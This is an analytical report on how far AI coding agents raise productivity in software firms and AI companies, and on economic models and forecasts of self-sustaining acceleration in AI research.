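Access to good models is not enough, since many organisations that pay for OpenAI's products hardly use Codex. The age of a firm's code is one reason. At the company He and colleagues studied, using AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The oldest code there dates only from 2012, so a bank with systems from the 1980s would presumably find agents harder to use. The newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole explanation.

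Cost matters more as use grows. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output rose about 1.7-fold over the same months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. A firm with 5,000 developers would pay about $51 million a year at the April rate. That is still much less than the developers' salaries, but a finance department would want evidence that the extra code was worth the expense.

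Security can delay adoption before cost becomes an issue. An agent that fixes bugs has to read source code and run commands, so a firm must decide which files, passwords and systems it can access. Johnston and colleagues mention permissions and security requirements as likely obstacles but don't measure their effect. A firm that lets agents write three times as much code must also plan how to review it, whether by hiring reviewers, trusting automated ones or accepting a backlog.

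Habits are also slow to change. At He and colleagues' company, announcing the target had little effect by itself, and the gains came as people used the tools more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing. Some of this gap probably reflects who chose to use AI heavily. A growing number of heavy users also feel mentally exhausted from supervising several agents at once, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

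### Whether organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor presented an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They don't expect AI to stop improving, and they take the automation of AI research seriously.

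Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They think people too often either dismiss this bottleneck or treat it as permanent. They would instead ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

The findings on software fit this argument fairly well. Developers produced far more code almost as soon as they had agents, but releases grew much less and the use of new apps didn't grow. The company in He and colleagues' study needed ten months to double its output, even with unlimited tools and determined management.

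The best argument against expecting slow adoption is that AI can speed up organisational change too. Johnston and colleagues point out that factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around small motors. By contrast, a software team can try a new way of working in an afternoon and drop it the next day. At OpenAI, Codex's share of AI output in departments such as law and recruiting rose from about 20 per cent to about 75 per cent within a month, with the help of training sessions.

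More capable AI can also take over the work that causes the delay. The company that He and colleagues describe had too few reviewers, and within months automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. If AI reviewers become reliable, better models will have removed an organisational bottleneck. New firms can avoid much of the problem by building their work around agents from the start, and can then take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

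These objections are strong for software, although nobody has shown that the automated review that let the company merge more code catches as many problems as the human review it replaced. The objections are weaker elsewhere. A hospital can't try a new way of treating patients as casually as a software team tries a new tool, and a regulator may need years of data however capable the AI is. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore more convincing about medicine or the economy as a whole than about a company that mostly produces software.

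### How far the findings apply to AI research

AI companies differ from other software companies, mostly in ways that should make agents more useful. They pay for much heavier use. The average developer at He and colleagues' company used $856 worth of Claude Code a month in April, while the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by August. Their staff know the models well, can use new ones before the public and can ask the people who build the tools to fix them. Much of their code is probably recent. According to Johnston and colleagues, outside organisations in June 2026 used Codex much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025. Studies of ordinary firms may therefore describe what AI companies were like six months to a year earlier.

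Expertise could increase or reduce the benefit of using a coding agent. Experts can give an agent better instructions and spot its mistakes sooner, but they have less to gain from help with work they already do quickly. METR's first trial found a slowdown among experts, while He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers who used newer tools.

The weak demand for new apps has little bearing on AI research, because a faster training program is useful to the company that wrote it even if nobody downloads it. But research has stages after coding that ordinary software lacks. A researcher who gets ten times as much code from agents still needs chips to run the experiments and time to interpret the results.

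Review is the bottleneck most likely to carry over to AI companies, and Anthropic already has a review backlog. The general pattern of large gains in code and smaller gains in finished work probably carries over too, but we cannot infer from the 30 per cent rise in releases how much faster AI research goes. An AI company could find out more by tracking its own work as Demirer and colleagues tracked software, counting the code its agents write, the experiments that use the code, the findings that hold up in larger runs and the improvements that reach the next model.

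## Models and forecasts that combine the constraints

Shortages of chips, data, reviewers and research judgement all limit AI research at the same time, so an estimate of any one of them can't show how far research will speed up. Economists have tried to combine them by modelling a feedback loop in which better algorithms make better models, better models add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends on whether improvements grow or shrink with each pass through the loop.

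### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop with three factors.

The return to research is how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort increases. If doubling the effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, the return is 1. Research effort combines people, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs research agents. The return takes into account that ideas get harder to find, as they have in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

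The next factor is how much more research a company gets done with the same staff and chips when its models improve. Most of the bottlenecks limit this gain. If every new idea has to wait for a free chip or a busy reviewer, a better model adds little.

The last is how much more capable a model the company can train with the same compute when its algorithms become more efficient. A shortage of good training data would reduce this gain.

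Write A for algorithmic efficiency, R for research effort, C for capability and r for the return to research. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where ε(R, C) is the percentage by which R rises when C rises by 1 per cent, and ε(C, A) is the same for C and A. Above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff or chips. Below 1, AI still makes research faster, but progress would eventually slow down without more of those inputs.

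### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year and that staff and chips at the leading companies roughly tripled too, which gives an r of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

They estimate the last factor, ε(C, A), using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, doubling training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency produces the same gain. They define C as e raised to the power of the ECI score, which makes ε(C, A) about 6.5. A different scale for C would change ε(C, A) and ε(R, C) in opposite directions, leaving their product unchanged.

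The condition is now 1 × ε(R, C) × 6.5 > 1, so ε(R, C) has to exceed about 0.15. This means one more ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured that directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no uplift then and that the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff poll is right. If the gain is spread evenly across the 16 points, each point adds ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent.

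The product is then 0.56. If a new discovery made algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, the loop would add another 5.6 per cent, then 3.2 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 23 per cent. AI would more than double the value of the discovery, but the extra gains would shrink toward zero.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and technical workers in METR's survey reported much smaller gains in value than in speed. If the true uplift is twofold, the gain per point falls to about 4 per cent. The poll also covers only people's own output, while research effort depends on compute as well as labour. Under Greenblatt's weighting of the two, a fourfold gain in labour increases research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5 per cent per point. The staff were also rating Mythos Preview, so their answers don't quite match a 16-point gap that ends at Opus 4.8.

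However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first ten points raised uplift from 1 to 1.5 and the last six raised it from 1.5 to 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last six points would have added about 16 per cent, just above the threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that each ECI point has been adding more uplift than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues also think the response is rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

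Their other way of estimating the response gives less reason to expect acceleration soon. It treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If companies spend their money efficiently, the effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by inference's share of R&D spending. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, research agents would have to take up half of all R&D spending under the 30 per cent estimate, and all of it under the 15 per cent estimate. No company publishes this share. But the 15 to 30 per cent range comes from combining separate studies of different tasks and older models, and may badly understate how much a point adds for today's agents.

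### How easily the verdict changes

The table changes one assumption at a time. The fivefold growth in research effort is an invented value, and the other rates of algorithmic progress are published estimates.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
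| Algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Uplift is 2 | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Uplift is 12 | 15% | 16% | 1.01 |

Anson Ho's estimate of tenfold yearly progress is high enough to reverse the conclusion. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. This supports a faster rate than the original calibration uses, because algorithms would account for more of the models' gains. But if research effort was also growing faster by then, the return to research would rise by less than the table suggests.

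Anthropic's staff now informally estimate an uplift of 12. That doesn't put the company over the threshold, because the estimate covers only labour. The staff also now use stronger models than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points.

The value of 6.5 is uncertain because it assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect on a model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important algorithms help more in larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. The real relationship is surely less extreme. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, in which case they could look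 for different methods if compute stopped growing.

### When agents run out of easy gains

The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap to run but can reach only the lower branches. People can reach every apple but find them more slowly. If the robot can reach a share h of the apples, the share left on the tree is

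h × e^(−p−q) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

where p is the search effort of people and q is that of agents. The agents' effort appears only in the first term, so however long they search, they never pick anything from the upper branches.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that $1 million of human search finds 63 per cent of whatever is left.

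| Spent on agents | Apples left | Cost of the same progress with people |
|---|---|---|
| $179,000 | 67% | $405,000 |
| $358,000 | 61% | $492,000 |
| Unlimited | 60% | $511,000 |

The first $179,000 is a bargain, but the second $179,000 buys progress that people could have made for $87,000. So a sensible company would stop after the first and spend the rest of its budget on people, who would keep finding the same proportion of the remaining apples.

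This model predicts a jump with each new generation of agents, followed by a return to the old rate of progress, whereas most models of AI research predict a lasting increase in the rate when AI starts to help. The jumps may be hard to see because companies release models often, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and AI also helps people do their own work.

Several results from early 2026 fit the model. Over two days, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program that he had already tuned by hand. About 20 of the changes worked in combination and cut the time to match GPT-2 by roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy called them real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT contest, two of the agents' contributions gained about 1 per cent each, while Muon, which humans invented, gained 21 per cent.

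Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to a well-optimised program. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence. In METR's later NanoGPT test, the best agent had a horizon of $3,300, or 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour, which is below the low end of their range.

Whether the jumps could turn into sustained acceleration depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' present ability. If there are many, each generation of agents finds enough of them to make the next one considerably more capable. If the next gains require an idea as deep as Muon, the process stalls until people find it. Cunningham and Shetty guess that pretraining, where tests are expensive, has relatively few easy gains left for agents. Better prompts and tools for existing models are cheaper to test, so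 agents should do well at finding them.

The model leaves out the cost of experiments and assumes that agents search at random within their reach. An agent that learned which branches to try first would do better.

Progress can also stall when AI improves only some of the algorithms a company needs. Suppose that two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The run now needs 55 per cent of the original compute, so overall efficiency has risen 1.8-fold. Further work on that process can never raise the overall gain above 2-fold. Some algorithms, such as the low-level code that runs on the chips, can also only be made so efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which would look like the start of self-sustaining growth while they lasted.

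### Progress that stays within checkable tasks

Self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow, because the feedback loop needs only the capabilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely, at least at first, in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than across the economy.

The best evidence of acceleration so far has the same limitation, because METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly covered tasks with clear answers. A doubling on those tasks is compatible with much slower improvement in research judgement.

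Narrow progress might still spread to other tasks. An AI system that excelled only at optimising benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with work that is hard to check. But it might equally produce a long series of small efficiency gains, and the model does not determine which is more likely.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each inference chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other, unlike in the three-factor condition, where a strong factor can make up for a weak one.

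The reason is that research is subject to two limits at once. If people must do a share 1 − α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human staff alone and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times L when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times L when it can do nine-tenths. But output also can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. If the company's chips supply AI labour worth ten times its staff, the total is 11 times L, so the higher limit of 370 makes no difference until the chips do more work.

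To calibrate efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance, which gives about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates must exceed 1 for progress to sustain itself, and for efficiency it is just above that, at 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that he attributes to better software, he gets a capability ratio of 3.45, well above 1.

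These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the rest. He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which was the case in 80 per cent of the runs. The result depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest, but it did in 85 per cent of the runs in the fastest fifth.

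The capability result is weaker than a ratio of 3.45 suggests. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, agents kept long projects running but made poor decisions on questions that a good researcher would have settled in minutes. If the remaining human work is hard because it requires judgement, not because it is long, a longer time horizon will automate less of it than the model predicts. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with clear results, and they may not represent the work of a research laboratory.

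Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, which could be the most important bottleneck. He also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, and counts better-than-human research judgement only as an efficiency gain. Leaving out compute makes sustained acceleration look easier than it is, while the other two assumptions may make it look harder. His result and the three-factor calibration are therefore closer than they seem. One gives a product of 0.56 and the other barely passes the threshold, but plausible changes to the rate of algorithmic progress would move either across it.

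### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasters must either choose values for these uncertain quantities or use methods that don't require them. The AI Futures Project has published its choices several times in a year, so outsiders can see how its forecasts change with the evidence.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid automation. They later revised the figure to 75 per cent. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on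 coding uplift and revenue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and their dates barely moved.

In November, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts substantially. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with this system and no human researchers would do better than one with the best human team in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

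METR's assessment of Anthropic was their main reason. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date | Treatment of bottlenecks |
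|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Assumes that each point keeps adding more |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No further speed-up, but self-reports may be too high |
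| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Includes the effect of automation on later progress |

The methods agree quite well, but they aren't independent, because most depend on recent figures from one company, Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Tadepalli's separate article, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, AI accounts for a factor of less than 1.4 in a doubling of pace, and the acceleration is much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues found that their full model gave later dates when they also required it to match a smaller AI effect in May. They published quickly and said the modelling might contain errors.

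The straight-line methods also assume that research judgement and the other remaining tasks will be automated at the recent rate, which is the assumption most in doubt. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which supports the assumption at least for a few months.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is somewhat less aggressive. In May 2026 he gave a chance of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that most AI progress comes from engineering, which AI can already largely do, so a system may not need radical new ideas to build its successor. He expects the first demonstration on a small model, since frontier models cost much more and need the work of many skilled people.

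Part of Clark's evidence is PostTrainBench, which measures how well agents can turn small raw models into useful ones. By April the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the companies' own versions of the models. The shadow evaluations, two months after his essay, supported his distinction between engineering and research. The agents failed at the research, so his forecast depends mainly on how much frontier progress requires it.

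OpenAI's March 2028 date is a goal, so readers can't infer from it how likely the company thinks success is. The goal is also less demanding than either forecast, because people would still supervise the automated researcher. OpenAI could reach it while compute and human decisions still limited the overall pace.

Forecasters outside the AI companies have been more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective training compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before coding agents were widely used.

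### The sceptical forecasts

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open language models, responded to *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He expected AI to make research easier and faster but not to produce an obvious acceleration. He argued that automated coding helps most with well-defined problems, whereas researchers rely on looking through data, building intuitions and making risky bets. In one of his projects, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach models to follow instructions also improved their mathematics. He considered this a lucky find that an agent trying to raise a score would not have looked for.

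Later evidence has gone against part of this forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rather than to automated research. METR's assessment then found a further increase at Anthropic and tentatively credited most of it to AI. Lambert's description of research has held up better, since agents still do badly when a project has no score.

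He also suggested a test. If companies believed that extra research compute would bring very rapid progress, they would not let research's share of compute fall. At OpenAI, that share fell to about half in 2025. The fall is weaker evidence against that belief than it seems, because a company short of chips may serve customers now to afford more research later.

A commenter on Lambert's essay agrees that research is messy but argues that *AI 2027* already allows for this. In that scenario, fully automated coding makes research only five times as fast, and people working without AI help would need about five more years to get from there to AI that can do all of the research. The commenter thinks a threefold speedup is more realistic. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the research still needs people.

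Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies replacing each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. That would be 900 times as much labour, but the researchers thought progress might be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mostly because experiments would still need compute and time.

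If the pace of progress rises with some power of labour, their answers correspond to exponents between 0.10 and 0.44. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would make progress 42 times as fast, well above even the most optimistic answer.

Recent experience is compatible with the researchers' range. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast by making its staff 12 times as productive, the exponent is 0.21. If it has made them only 4 times as productive, the exponent is 0.38. Neither figure shows what would happen with 900 times the labour, because compute may limit research much more by then. The range also comes from old interviews with only five researchers. Some expected large gains from better-designed experiments and others expected small ones, and two years of better coding tools have not resolved that disagreement.

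### What economists want companies to publish

Companies could settle several of these disputes with figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they want, and most items would help to measure a particular part of their condition:

| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, for the return to research |
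| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in research effort, for the return to research |
| Spending on experiment compute by field and year | The return to research, and how far compute limits agents |
| Total R&D spending, with an index of input prices | A second estimate of growth in research effort |
| Spending on inference for research | The return to research, and the response of research effort to capability |
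| Randomised trials that compare stronger and weaker models | The response of research effort to capability |
| Progress by agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | The response of research effort to capability |
| Interviews with staff about where AI falls short | The reasons why that response is weak or strong |
| Algorithmic gains at several sizes of training run | The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency |
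| Compute used after pretraining | The response of capability to training compute |

They would also like figures on data spending, revenue and the cost of raising money, to estimate the loop that runs through sales.

The training compute of recent models looks like the best place to start. Companies know it exactly, and the figures would narrow a range of estimates that is wide enough to reverse the conclusion by itself. Tadepalli also wants better data on efficiency, but training figures alone wouldn't be enough for his model, which requires the cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance.

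How research effort responds to capability will remain the hardest factor to measure. An ordinary trial compares people with and without AI, but the condition depends on the effect of one additional ECI point. A company could measure that effect by giving some teams a new model a few weeks before others, as it may do anyway in a staged internal release.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model R&D into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI has automated it. But it publishes only the totals. With the individual ratings, outsiders could check whether the tasks people still do are mostly long ones, as his model assumes, or mostly ones that need judgement.
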